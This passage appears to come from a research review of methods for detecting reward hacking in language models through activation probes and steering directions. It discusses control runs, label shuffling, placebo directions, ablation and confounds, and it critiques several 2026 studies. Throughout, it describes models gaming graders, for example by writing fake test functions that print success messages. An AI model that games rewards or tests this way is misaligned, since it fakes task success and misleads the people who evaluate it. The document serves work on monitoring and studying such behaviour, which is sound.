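Both models process exactly the same tokens, so the text cannot explain a large representation part. But the difference may still have nothing to do with hacking, because reinforcement training also changes activations in unrelated ways.

A July 2026 experiment measured such a change in a model with no loophole to exploit. The experimenter trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with GRPO to evaluate arithmetic expressions from left to right, and a program compared each answer with the true value. Accuracy on sampled answers rose from 0.50 to 0.89. The experimenter then ran the same correct answers through both the original and trained models.

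The weights had changed by about 0.03% on average, and by almost the same proportion in every layer. The relative change in the activations grew with depth, from near zero at the input to about 25% at the last layer. To check whether any weight change of that size would do this, the experimenter added random noise to the original weights, scaled to match the change that training had made to each matrix. In the deep layers, this noise changed the activations about 100 times less than training had.

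Random noise has so little effect because a random change to a weight matrix spreads over all its input directions. If the matrix has $n$ inputs, the noise changes the output for a typical input by only $1/\sqrt{n}$ as much as a change of the same size that lines up with that input. With 900 inputs, the noise has 30 times less effect in a single matrix. Training updates depend on the inputs the model processed, so they line up with similar inputs much better than noise does.

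The change was also concentrated in a few directions. In the early to middle layers, one direction explained 40 to 50% of it, and the top five explained 60 to 77%. This model had only learned arithmetic, but a researcher who found a similarly dominant direction in a model that had learned to hack might well call it the hacking direction. The exact figures come from one training run of a very small model, so they may not carry over to other models.

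Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, studied what such changes consist of. They tracked 13 checkpoints of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct during GRPO training on mathematics, using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can often interpret. They trained one autoencoder on activations from all the checkpoints, so each feature corresponded to the same direction at every checkpoint. They took the activations at the last token of the prompt, so differences in the checkpoints' responses could not affect the comparison.

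About ten features accounted for most of the change, which was largest in the late layers. The features that grew stronger corresponded to arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas and the start of new reasoning steps. Adding them to the original model's activations raised the share of answers in the required format from 9% to 60%, compared with 53% for the trained model. Short training had mostly taught the model to format its answers so that the grader could find them.

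A model that learns to hack probably learns the format too, since environments such as LeetCode also reward correct formatting. Du and colleagues found that about 86% of feature strengthening happened in the first 50 steps. If the LeetCode runs behave similarly, a checkpoint saved after the format has settled but before hacking takes over would be a better reference than the original model, although the comparison would still include unrelated changes that come later.

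The size of the unrelated change depends on where researchers measure it. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning alone had almost the same activations as their base models on the same prompt, with cosines of 0.9998 or higher (angles of about one degree or less). A relative change of 0.25, as in the arithmetic experiment, would give a cosine of about 0.97 if it were at right angles to the original activation. One likely reason for the gap is that Tsatsos used prompts, while the arithmetic experiment used responses of the kind that training had rewarded. The base models, and perhaps the amount of training, also differed.

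### A control run without the loophole

The remedy is to train the same starting model a second time with the loophole closed. This control run should use the same problems, settings and number of steps. It will show the changes in format, confidence and task skill that reinforcement training causes in general, and researchers can subtract these from the changes in the hacking run.

Write $\mu_L(T)$, $\mu_C(T)$ and $\mu_0(T)$ for the average activations of the loophole model, the control model and the starting model on the same text $T$. The change in the first minus the change in the second is

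$$[\mu_L(T) - \mu_0(T)] - [\mu_C(T) - \mu_0(T)] = \mu_L(T) - \mu_C(T).$$

The starting model's score cancels out when one run's change is subtracted from the other's, but it still shows how much of the change the two runs share. In the invented example, the score for the hacked responses rose from 3.0 in the starting model to 3.5 in the loophole model. Suppose the control model's activations give the same responses a score of 3.3. Then 0.3 of the 0.5 rise would have happened without any loophole, leaving 0.2.

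If researchers have both hacked responses $H$ and clean responses $K$ to the same prompts, they can subtract once more:

$$[\mu_L(H) - \mu_L(K)] - [\mu_C(H) - \mu_C(K)].$$

This is the loophole model's same-prompt contrast minus the control model's. Any difference between the models that affects all responses equally cancels out. If the result is close to zero, the control model represents the difference between hacked and clean code about as well as the loophole model does, and the direction is a poor candidate for something the loophole taught.

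Weight changes also suggest that loophole-free training has its own dominant direction. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared a clean run of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with one that learned to hack on mathematics problems. For each weight matrix, they compared the main direction of change since the start of training at steps 20 and 80. The similarity averaged about 0.8 in the clean run and about 0.2 lower in the hacking run, where it sometimes fell below 0.1 in the worst layers. So training can produce a large and stable direction of change without any hacking. This was a preliminary workshop study, and changes in weights do not translate directly into changes in activations.

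Several studies of reward hacking include control runs, usually for other purposes. Wong and colleagues trained models on a loophole-free version of each environment to see how well an honest model could perform. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* used a control run to define hacking, counting a model as hacking once training with the loophole had given it a higher reward than its loophole-free counterpart. Under that rule, the two runs can stop after different numbers of steps, so anyone comparing their activations would have to choose checkpoints with a similar amount of training.

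The control model's training data should also match the reward-hacking data in topic and style. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trained its monitor on activations from two versions of each model, both produced by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. One version was fine-tuned only on examples of reward hacking, and the other, a benign control, on non-hacking data from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The two datasets may differ in topic and style as well as in hacking, and a monitor could use any of these differences to tell the versions apart. Honest answers to the same tasks would make a closer control.

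Even a well-matched control run leaves some differences. A model that can't hack has to solve problems to get reward, so it may become a better programmer than the hacking model. The difference between the two models then includes, with a negative sign, what the control learned about programming. Hacked code is also much more likely under the hacking model than under the control model, which would almost never write it, and activations may reflect how likely the text is. Clean responses that the control model would rarely write could help check for this.

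Two runs can also diverge by chance. Wong and colleagues ran every experiment ten times with the training data in different orders. With at least two control runs, researchers can subtract one from the other to measure the difference that arises when neither model had a loophole. A hacking direction should be clearly larger than this difference.

### Both checkpoints need the same prompt

The prompt confound can return if the loophole comes with extra text, such as the phrase about `run_tests()` in the LeetCode environment. If each model processes the prompts it was trained on, the difference between their representations includes the effect of that phrase. Both models must therefore process the same version, even though one was not trained on it. The safest approach is to run the comparison once with the phrase and once without, and see whether the result changes.

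Chat models usually receive their input in a chat template, with markers around each turn, while base models receive plain text. This mismatch can distort a comparison between them. In *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, Nakamura (2026) subtracted the activations of three base models from those of their instruction-tuned versions, first with the usual formats and then with the chat template for both. For Llama-3.1-8B, capturing 95% of the change took about 46 directions when the formats differed and 12 when they matched. For Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, matching the formats roughly halved the number of directions.

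Matching the format did not isolate the change related to safety. Across the three models, the main direction of change on harmful requests had cosines of only 0.18 to 0.39 with a known refusal direction, which is the instruction-tuned model's average activation on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones. When Nakamura subtracted the average change on harmless requests, the cosines rose to between 0.50 and 0.86. Some of this agreement results from how the changes were calculated. On average, the changes left after subtraction equal the refusal direction minus the base model's version of it, so they already contain the refusal direction.

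Subtracting the change on harmless inputs takes less compute than training a control model, but it can remove part of what the model learned. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a finding by Minder and colleagues that fine-tuning on a narrow task shifts a model's activations even on unrelated text, and that the task can be identified from the shift. If learning to hack has a similar effect, part of the change will appear on every input, and the subtraction will remove it. Comparing against a control model would preserve it, because the control model never learned the hack.

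### What the probe score can miss

An old probe can still work after a direction has changed. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied them to successors made by distillation (training on a stronger model's answers) or instruction tuning. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC on the main test set changed by no more than 0.027. In the distilled models, directions for 38 labels unrelated to safety had turned by similar amounts. So if a hacking direction turns during training, researchers should check how far unrelated directions turned before linking the change to hacking.

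Whether the probe was used as a training signal also matters, because such a probe can stop measuring what it was built to detect as the model's representations shift.

An unchanged score is also hard to interpret. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested whether six base models and their post-trained versions could judge if statements, including negated ones, were true. Probes could recover the truth almost perfectly from every model, but several base models answered poorly until post-training fixed their answers. Training had changed how these models used information they already represented. When Laubrock copied activations between checkpoints, the improvement came from the positions after the statement, from about the middle layers on, so a probe on the statement itself could have missed it. Laubrock did not study reward hacking, but a model could similarly represent a loophole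 equally well before and after training and only start to exploit it afterwards. The representation part of the split would then be close to zero even though training had taught the model to hack.

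## Which controls tell a behaviour from its confounds?

Same-prompt contrasts and loophole-free control runs remove some confounds by design, but differences such as response length can remain. The contrasts also need mixed groups, and the control runs need a second training run. Researchers can also test a direction after finding it. Seven controls are in common use, and a direction that passes one can still fail another.

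### Hold out prompts, then whole templates

A probe can learn which problems the model tends to hack and recognise them in the test set. To prevent this, researchers should assign whole problems, not individual responses, to training or testing. For Wong and colleagues' coding probe, three hacking models each wrote five responses per problem. Splitting 15 responses per problem at random, with 80% for training, would put about 96% of the problems in both sets. Jiang and colleagues avoided this overlap by training on 375 problems and testing on 315 others. They also kept all responses to a problem in the same fold when they used cross-validation to select their detectors.

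Unseen problems can also vary in difficulty, so a probe that detects difficulty will work on them too. A held-out test therefore needs a within-problem score as well as a pooled one.

Holding out problems also does not control for wording that recurs with every problem. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) studied whether eight models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, abandon a correct answer when the user objects. They derived directions by comparing, for each trivia question, activations from cases where the model gave in with activations from cases where it held firm, and they tested each direction on a question left out of its training. But the models always chose the most likely next token, so the same prompt led to the same response. A question could have both outcomes only if the objections differed, for example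 if the model gave in to a plain objection but not to an emotional one. The same four types of objection came up with every question, so leaving out a question did not remove these differences. Leaving out a type of objection would test whether the direction depends on that type.

Testing a probe on a held-out condition can greatly change its score. In an experiment on a model trained to cheat, probes on prompt activations had an AUROC of about 0.85 within the experimental conditions, but scored near chance on a condition held out entirely.

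New templates help tell a behaviour from its confound only if they break the link between prompt and label, and Kumar's eight answer styles did not break it. A failed transfer is also ambiguous, because the model may represent the behaviour along a different direction under a different prompt. In *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) treats success on the same prompt and transfer to other prompts as separate kinds of evidence.

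### Shuffle the labels within each prompt

A probe with thousands of weights can fit labels that have nothing to do with what the activations represent. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by also training probes on random labels. In their control task for part-of-speech tagging, each word gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears, so a probe can learn the tags only by memorising words. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

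To adapt the idea to reward hacking, researchers shuffle the hacked and clean labels, retrain the probe and measure its score. The result depends heavily on whether they shuffle across all responses or only within each prompt. In the earlier worked example, a detector that recognised only prompt A reached a pooled AUROC of 0.77. If we shuffle the labels across all 200 responses, its score falls to about 0.5, and the gap of 0.27 looks like evidence of a hacking direction. If we shuffle only within each prompt, each prompt keeps its number of hacked responses, so the detector still scores 0.77 and the gap disappears.

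*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) makes the same distinction for positions instead of prompts. Its probes predict which internal states recover a correct answer, and some positions have higher success rates than others. One control gives every state at a position the same random label, and the other shuffles the real labels within each position, which preserves that position's success rate. All 50 probes outperformed the within-position control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

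High selectivity makes memorisation an unlikely explanation, but a prompt detector can also have high selectivity if the shuffling breaks the link between prompt and label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to mean that the representation encodes the target property, which is too strong when there is a confound.

The size of the gap is hard to interpret for other reasons too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that fixed random tags create an unnaturally simple task, where the best strategy is to memorise the tags of known words and guess the most common tag for new ones. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when a random model replaced the trained one. The control score therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe,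 which makes it risky to compare selectivity across checkpoints.

Researchers who pick the best layer or attention head should repeat that choice each time they shuffle the labels. When Aamir and Bin Adil searched 336 attention heads in the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best had an AUROC of 0.742. In about 5% of shuffles, the best head scored at least that high, so the result was only borderline evidence of a real signal.

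Shuffling labels within a question did not reveal the difference in objections. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 57.1% of first-layer heads scored above their own shuffled-label thresholds, compared with 25.0% in the middle third of the layers. First-layer heads have combined information from the tokens only once, so they are very unlikely to represent a decision to give in. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that part of the signal came from the prompt's wording. Shuffling breaks the outcome's link to wording along with all its other links, so a score above the threshold does not show which link the probe used.

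### Compare the probe with the text alone

Another control is to train separate classifiers on the prompt alone, the response length alone, and the full text, then compare each with the probe. If the prompt alone predicts hacking with an AUROC of 0.77, a probe's score of 0.82 on pooled data is much weaker evidence that the probe detects hacking itself. The baseline needs all the text that could affect the activations, including the system message. Kumar's word-frequency classifier evidently lacked the system message.

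Text baselines perform well when the hack is visible in code. Across both versions of the environment that Jiang and colleagues used, a word-frequency classifier had a within-problem AUROC of 0.953. The 22 simple code features scored 0.985, close to the best activation detector's 0.987.

However, two detectors can score similarly on a fixed dataset while using different information. Jiang and colleagues also used the word-frequency score as a penalty during GRPO training. The model learned to write hacks with few comments, and by step 240 the classifier's AUROC on the model's own passing responses had fallen from 0.96 to 0.14. An activation detector not used in the reward still flagged 96% of the shortcuts. A penalty based on the 22 code features kept working over the same 240 steps, so the problem was not with text in general.

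Researchers can also remove the words that give away a prompt's class and test the probe again. *The Illusion of Intent* did this for probes that detect malicious requests, and their AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10, which shows that the probes depended heavily on particular words. But the remaining activations still contained information, because a score that far below chance (0.5) means the probes consistently ranked the two classes in reverse. The edited prompts must still have differed systematically, perhaps because the removal affected the two classes differently.

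A text baseline cannot separate a confound from the behaviour if both are in the text. A weak baseline can also miss a shortcut that the probe uses.

### Regress out known confounds

Researchers can try to subtract the effect of a confound they can measure, such as response length. They fit a regression that predicts each coordinate of the activation from the confound, subtract the prediction, and train the probe on what remains.

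Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) applied this method to Qwen3-14B in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They gave the model 250 problems from each of three benchmarks, one each for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning. A linear probe at layer 32 identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. After they regressed out the source benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. They conclude that format explains the entire separation between the three kinds of reasoning.

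Regressing out the source would have reduced accuracy to chance even if the model represented the three kinds of reasoning perfectly. Each kind came from one benchmark, so the source variable was equivalent to the label. Regressing on it subtracts each class's own average activation, apart from a small remainder left by the regression's penalty. Once all the classes have the same average, the best-fitting logistic regression has weights of zero.

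Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that including the source may remove real signal, and they leave a version with only option count and length to future work. In a separate test on the two benchmarks with four options, the probe was still nearly perfect, so it did not need the option count. The study does show that its data cannot separate reasoning from source.

The additive model shows how much signal this kind of regression removes. Let $r$ be the correlation between the confound $p$ and the behaviour label $b$. After regressing the activations on $p$ alone, the difference in means between hacked and clean responses is

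$$d = (1 - r^2)\,v.$$

This control removes the confound's vector $u$, but it also removes a share $r^2$ of the behaviour's vector $v$, where $r$ is the correlation between the behaviour and the confound. In the worked example $r^2$ is about 0.27, so 73% of $v$ remains and its direction is correct. In the study of reasoning $r$ is 1, so none of $v$ remains. Fitting the behaviour and the confound together, then subtracting only the confound's part, preserves all of $v$. This works only if the two are not perfectly correlated, so researchers need some hacked and some clean examples at each value of the confound.

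An effect that survives the regression is more informative than one that disappears. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) adjusted its probe scores for the probability of each answer option and the number of tokens, neither of which duplicates the label. The measured difference was positive in all 16 comparisons. Its confidence interval was entirely above zero in 12 of them before the adjustment and in all 16 after it. These two variables are therefore unlikely to explain the effect, at least through a linear relationship. The method cannot rule out unmeasured confounds.

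### Try random and placebo directions

A direction may seem to work only because almost any direction would. The simplest check is to repeat the analysis with random directions, but this is a weak test. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction has a typical cosine of only about 0.016 with any given vector, so it will rarely line up with anything important. A harder test is to use a placebo direction, which researchers build in the same way as the real one but from an unrelated pair of concepts.

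A July 2026 study of gradient routing shows why the difference matters. Gradient routing is a training method that sends the updates from suspected hacks to a separate set of weights, which is discarded before deployment. The experimenter trained Qwen3-4B in the LeetCode environment with two adapters (small sets of added weights), one of which received those updates. The experimenter used a direction to decide which responses looked hacked.

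To save time, the experimenter added about four responses from a teacher, all of them hacked, to the model's own 28 or so in each of the first 30 training steps. After training, the model hacked at a rate of 0.323 without routing and 0.000 with routing based on the hacking direction. Routing based on a direction from vampires to werewolves also gave a rate of 0.000, and a random direction gave 0.094.

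Vampires are unrelated to test functions, so the placebo result led the experimenter to look for a confound. The teacher had written many of the hacks and none of the clean responses, so a direction probably only had to separate the teacher's text from the model's own. That would make the confound the source of the text, not the prompt. With only the random control, the hacking direction would have looked much better than it was. The comparison between the placebo and random directions is less certain because each evaluation used only 32 prompts, and a rate of 0.094 is about three hacked responses. The random direction also differed from the other two in lying outside the part of activation space that the adapters used.

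The experimenter then trained without the teacher, saved the first checkpoint that produced both a hack and a real solution, and tested directions as classifiers on held-out responses from the run. The metric was the F-beta score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged responses that are hacks) and recall $R$ (the share of hacks that the classifier flags):

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)PR}{\beta^2 P + R}.$$

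With $\beta = 0.5$, precision counts for more than recall. A classifier with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.4 scores 0.67, and swapping the two values lowers the score to 0.44. The experimenter chose this weighting because gradient routing still works when many hacks have no label, and because they guessed that it might fail if clean responses end up in the quarantine, though nobody had tested that guess.

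The experimenter scored each direction at four places in the model:

| How the direction was built | Residual stream | Weight gradients | Adapter input | Adapter output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten pairs | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Pairs the model wrote | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Vampires and werewolves | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Fitted to true labels | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

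No direction built without labels from the run scored above 0.5. Unlike with AUROC, 0.5 is not the score for guessing on this scale. If 20% of responses were hacks, flagging every response would score 0.24. The placebo is a better reference point than 0.5, and the pairs that the model wrote beat it at all four places, by 0.07 to 0.25. Those pairs probably contained some information about hacking, but not enough for a precise classifier. The handwritten pairs scored below the placebo on weight gradients. All of these results come from one early checkpoint of one 4-billion-parameter model.

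The experimenter also used the direction to set the adapters' starting weights, with opposite signs in the two adapters. In this unconfounded setting, the model hacked at a rate of 0.529 with the quarantine active and 0.195 once it was removed. But when the signs were reversed, the rate after removal was 0.22, so most of the apparent benefit may not have depended on which adapter started with the hacking direction.

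The number of control directions limits what a test can show. Sahoo and colleagues tried to correct wrong answers by pushing activations from one kind of reasoning towards another. Their direction corrected 40.0% of the answers, while 20 random directions corrected 31.7% on average. Five of the random directions did at least as well as theirs, which gives $p = (5+1)/(20+1) = 0.286$. The test had at most 15 problems, so the gap amounts to about one answer. The test found no detectable effect, but it doesn't rule one out.

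### Add the direction, then remove it

A direction can predict a behaviour without having any influence on it. Adding the direction to the activations tests whether it can change the behaviour. Removing it tests whether the model needs it. To remove a direction of length 1, researchers subtract the activation's projection onto it:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat d)\,\hat d.$$

Adding a direction is a weaker test than removing it, because a large enough addition can change behaviour even if the model does not normally use that direction. Researchers should also check that opposite interventions have opposite effects. In the experiment on a model trained to cheat, adding certain features and removing them both increased cheating, which suggests the interventions were disrupting the model more generally.

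One proposal is to rely on a probe only if it passes a necessity check, meaning that removing its direction reduces the behaviour. The supporting experiments covered refusal and sycophancy in four model families. On Gemma-2, the difference-in-means direction could detect and steer refusal, but removing it raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points, while removing the logistic-regression direction lowered it. On Llama-3, removing the difference-in-means direction reduced sycophancy, but removing the logistic-regression direction did not.

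The proposed explanation is that the difference in means can include a confound, such as formality or sentence length, that also varies a lot within each class. The experimenter therefore removed the largest direction of within-class variation and recomputed the difference in means to get a cleaned direction. On Gemma-2, removing the cleaned direction lowered refusal by 17 points. The full procedure uses the original direction if its cosine with the cleaned direction is at least 0.80, and the cleaned direction otherwise. It accepts the chosen direction only if the confidence interval for the change in behaviour excludes zero. The procedure sorted all 22 test cases correctly, but the experimenter had chosen the 0.80 threshold using those same cases. The experiments also did not include reward hacking, and later layers may rebuild what the intervention removes.

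Aamir and Bin Adil removed their capitulation direction from three models and measured how often each model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one:

| Model | AUROC of the direction | Change in switching rate, percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

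All three directions had exceeded their shuffled-label thresholds, but only one had a clear effect. Aamir and Bin Adil infer that a probe's quality predicts whether its direction matters causally. Three models is a small sample for that conclusion, and the interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B includes an effect as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B. Their negative control was a weak direction in a different model, so removing random and placebo directions from Qwen2.5-7B itself would be a closer comparison.

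If removing a probe direction doesn't change a model's behaviour, that does not prove the model can do without the information. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) removed probe directions from small sequence models and then trained new probes on the altered activations. The new probes were about as accurate as the old ones. If a model stores the same information in two coordinates, removing one leaves the other intact.

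Jiang then removed one direction after another until newly trained probes performed close to chance or the number of directions reached a limit. On two of the tasks, removing a single direction had reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing up to 100 reduced above-chance accuracy by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and model, while removing random sets of the same size reduced it by at most 4%. Retraining the probe after a removal takes little compute and shows whether the removal worked.

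Even a direction that passes both causal tests may represent part of the prompt, because these tests find directions that affect a behaviour, including those that represent features of the prompt that cause it. For example, if the direction represents the sentence about `run_tests()`, removing the direction could prevent the hack, because the model would lose its cue that the function exists, and adding it could make hacking more common.

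### Repeat the analysis with other tokens

A probe's score may also depend on which response tokens the researchers average. A September 2026 experiment tested this after probes had failed to transfer between two kinds of deception. Probes trained on role-playing responses had ranked deliberately poor answers below honest ones, with AUROCs of 0.157 to 0.273 on five models. The role-playing responses were free-form dialogue and the test answers had a rigid multiple-choice layout, so the difference in format might have caused the reversal.

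The experimenter trained one probe on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's activations averaged over the whole response and another on activations averaged over the last four tokens. Both probes then scored 912 answers, first in their original form and then rewritten as one fixed sentence that stated the chosen option.

| Tokens averaged | Original answers | Fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 |
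| Last four | 0.577 | 0.385 |

The same rewriting raised one AUROC by 0.207 and lowered the other by 0.192. These changes differed by 0.400 (95% interval 0.350 to 0.448), and still by 0.395 after the experimenter fixed an error in how the code split some training responses. A researcher who used only one averaging rule could have concluded that the format hid the signal or that it supplied it, depending on the rule.

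The experiment does not show which feature of the format was responsible. The fixed sentence removed both the reasoning and the layout, and each averaging rule had its own probe. A question's source dataset alone gave an AUROC of 0.946, although the opposite changes also appeared within each dataset.

Agreement between rules is more reassuring. Jiang and colleagues' detectors scored 0.974 with fixed averages and last tokens, 0.982 with learned weights on the tokens, and 0.987 with the eight highest-scoring tokens, so their main result does not depend on one choice of rule. But a probe that detects the system message may also score well under all of these rules.

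| Control | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts and templates | Memorised problems and reliance on particular wording | Difficulty, and any contrast that every template repeats |
| Labels shuffled within each prompt | Overfitting, lucky choices of layer, and hack rates that differ between prompts | Length, style and anything else that goes with hacking within a prompt |
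| Text-only baselines | Shortcuts in the prompt, wording or length | Whether the telling text is a confound or the behaviour itself |
| Regression on known confounds | Linear effects of confounds that researchers measured | Unmeasured confounds; it can also remove real signal |
| Random and placebo directions | Data so easy to separate that an unrelated direction works | Confounds that affect only the real direction |
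| Adding and removing the direction | Directions that predict the behaviour but do not affect it | Prompt features that cause the behaviour, and duplicate copies of the information |
| Other choices of tokens | Dependence on length, layout or position | Confounds present in every token, such as the system message |

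## Which reported reward-hacking directions hold up?

Five studies from 2026 report high scores for detecting reward hacking from activations, but none applied all of these controls. Jiang and colleagues came closest by comparing hacked and clean responses to the same problem, though most of their data came from prompts that encouraged cheating. The other high scores could partly come from differences between problems, differences between the models that wrote the responses, or features of the hack visible in the text.

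| Study | Models | Positive and negative training examples | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From Rebound to Remedy* | Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.2-3B | Sentences about gaming a measure and about doing the task properly | AUROC 0.970 |
| Wong and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Hacked and clean responses from each environment | AUROC 0.911 to 0.983 |
| Arithmetic experiment | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Hacked and honest answers from one checkpoint | AUROC 0.998 |
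| *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* | Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters | Activations from a model trained on hacks and from a control model | F1 of 0.76 to 0.96 on models trained on some hacks |
| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Coding attempts with and without a shortcut | AUROC 0.987 within one problem |

### A direction built from sentences about cheating

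*From Rebound to Remedy* built its shortcut direction from pairs of sentences that contained no code. It used 80 pairs for each of three concepts: taking shortcuts, deception, and awareness of being evaluated. In one shortcut pair, a metric rewards people for closing support tickets. One speaker plans to close the tickets without fixing anything, and the other plans to fix the underlying problem. The researchers computed the direction as the difference in mean activations across 60 of the shortcut pairs, using the last token of each sentence and layers 60% to 75% of the way through the model. The direction ranked all 20 remaining pairs correctly.

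None of the sentences comes from a coding task, so the direction can't have picked up the wording of the LeetCode training prompts during its construction.

But the pairs may have their own confound. In all three shortcut pairs printed in the paper, the cheating speaker says "I can" and the honest speaker says "I should". If the other pairs follow the same pattern, the direction partly represents the difference between "can" and "should". The 20 held-out pairs would not reveal this, because they would follow the pattern too.

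On responses from training, the shortcut direction separated hacks from other responses with an AUROC of 0.970, while placebo directions for verbosity, formality and code style scored 0.51 to 0.57. The low placebo scores make it unlikely that almost any direction would have worked, which was the problem the vampire direction revealed in the gradient-routing experiment. But all three placebos concern style, and hacked responses also differ in content because they contain a fake test function that prints a success message. A harder placebo would be a direction built from sentences about testing or printing that don't involve cheating.

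The evaluation-awareness direction concerns tests, so it can serve as a partial control for that topic. Its average score rose moderately as Phi-4-mini learned to hack and stayed mostly flat for Llama, whereas the shortcut score rose substantially in both models. So the shortcut direction probably responds to more than the topic of testing.

It is less clear whether the direction separates hacked from clean responses to the same problem. The 0.970 figure appears to pool responses from different problems and training steps. In these runs, successful hacking became dominant after about step 25, so anything else that changed during training would also correlate with the label. The researchers could check this with their existing data, because each training step sampled 16 responses to each of 16 prompts.

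### What a cosine of 0.99 shows

The researchers also re-extracted the three directions from two models after training, one with access to the test function and one without. Every new direction had a cosine of at least 0.99 with the original. *From Rebound to Remedy* concludes that training had not reorganised the concepts, and that directions from the starting model remain valid for studying the trained models.

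Each direction is calculated from the sentences alone, so a high cosine shows only that both models process the difference between the sentences in nearly the same way. The score of a hacked response also depends on the response's own activation, which can change during training even if the direction does not.

Suppose the sentence direction is $(1, 0)$ both before and after training, so the cosine between the two directions is 1. Before training, a hacked response differs from a clean one by $(2, 0)$. After training, it differs by $(0.5, 3)$. The model now represents the hack mostly along a coordinate that the sentences do not use. The cosine between the sentence direction and the hacking difference has fallen from 1 to 0.16, but comparing the sentence directions from before and after training would not detect this change.

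The model trained without access to the tests also had cosines of at least 0.99. This measure therefore can't distinguish a model that learned to hack from one that did not.

### An unresolved question about the prompt token

*From Rebound to Remedy* also used the direction during training, to penalise responses that looked like shortcuts. It projects an activation from each rollout onto the direction to get a score $s_i$, then standardises the scores within the group:

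$$z_i = \frac{s_i - \bar s}{\max(\sigma_s,\, 0.1)}.$$

Here $\bar s$ and $\sigma_s$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. Only rollouts with a positive $z_i$ lose reward. One version subtracts $\alpha z_i$ from the reward, and the other multiplies the reward by $1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z_i)$, where $\sigma(z_i)$ is the logistic function. With $\alpha = 2$, the value in the main experiments, the multiplicative version would change the reward of a hack one standard deviation above its group's average from 3.5 to about −1.6.

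The paper describes the activation as coming from "the prompt's last-token hidden states". But all the rollouts in a GRPO group share a prompt, so they have the same activation at that token. Every $s_i$ would then equal the average, so every $z_i$ would be zero and neither version would change any reward.

Yet the version of the method that multiplies the reward reduced the hack rate from 99.9% to 24.9% for Phi-4-mini and from 78.9% to 15.1% for Llama. Rounding errors could matter in this version, because $\sigma(z_i)$ is about 0.5 as soon as $z_i$ is slightly above zero, and with $\alpha = 2$ this removes nearly all of the reward. But rounding would remove the reward from hacks and honest solutions alike. It also could not explain why the version that subtracts a penalty reduced the hack rate to 64.8% for Phi-4-mini and 47.8% for Llama, because tiny values of $z_i$ have almost no effect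 in that version.

Most likely, the description is wrong and the training code reads a token from the response, perhaps the last token of the prompt and response together. The paper's text is not enough to confirm this.

The answer also affects how to interpret the AUROC of 0.970, because the paper doesn't specify which tokens it used for that analysis. If it used the last prompt token, the AUROC would be 0.5 within every group of responses to the same prompt, and the whole result would come from differences between problems and training steps. If the method used response tokens, its success would be indirect evidence that the direction separates hacks from clean responses within a group, since a score shared by the whole group would have no effect.

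Even then, the comparison lacks a penalty based on an unrelated direction, which might also have slowed the spread of hacking. Another experiment in the paper has the same gap. The researchers removed the positive part of the activation along the shortcut direction while the model generated its training responses. This reduced the hack rates to 72.3% and 53.4%, but they didn't compare it with removing an unrelated direction.

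### Probes trained inside and outside the environment

Wong and colleagues trained "inside" probes on hacked and clean responses from the environment itself, and "outside" probes on other datasets about a related behaviour. Both kinds were small neural networks that learn which tokens to weight, so neither corresponds to a single direction.

| Environment | AUROC, inside probe | AUROC, outside probe | Data for the outside probe |
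|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.983 | 0.84 | Deception, sycophancy and sandbagging |
| Medical chat | 0.911 | 0.65 | Sycophancy, with personas in the system message |
| Biography | 0.918 | 0.68 | Hallucinations that other researchers had labelled |

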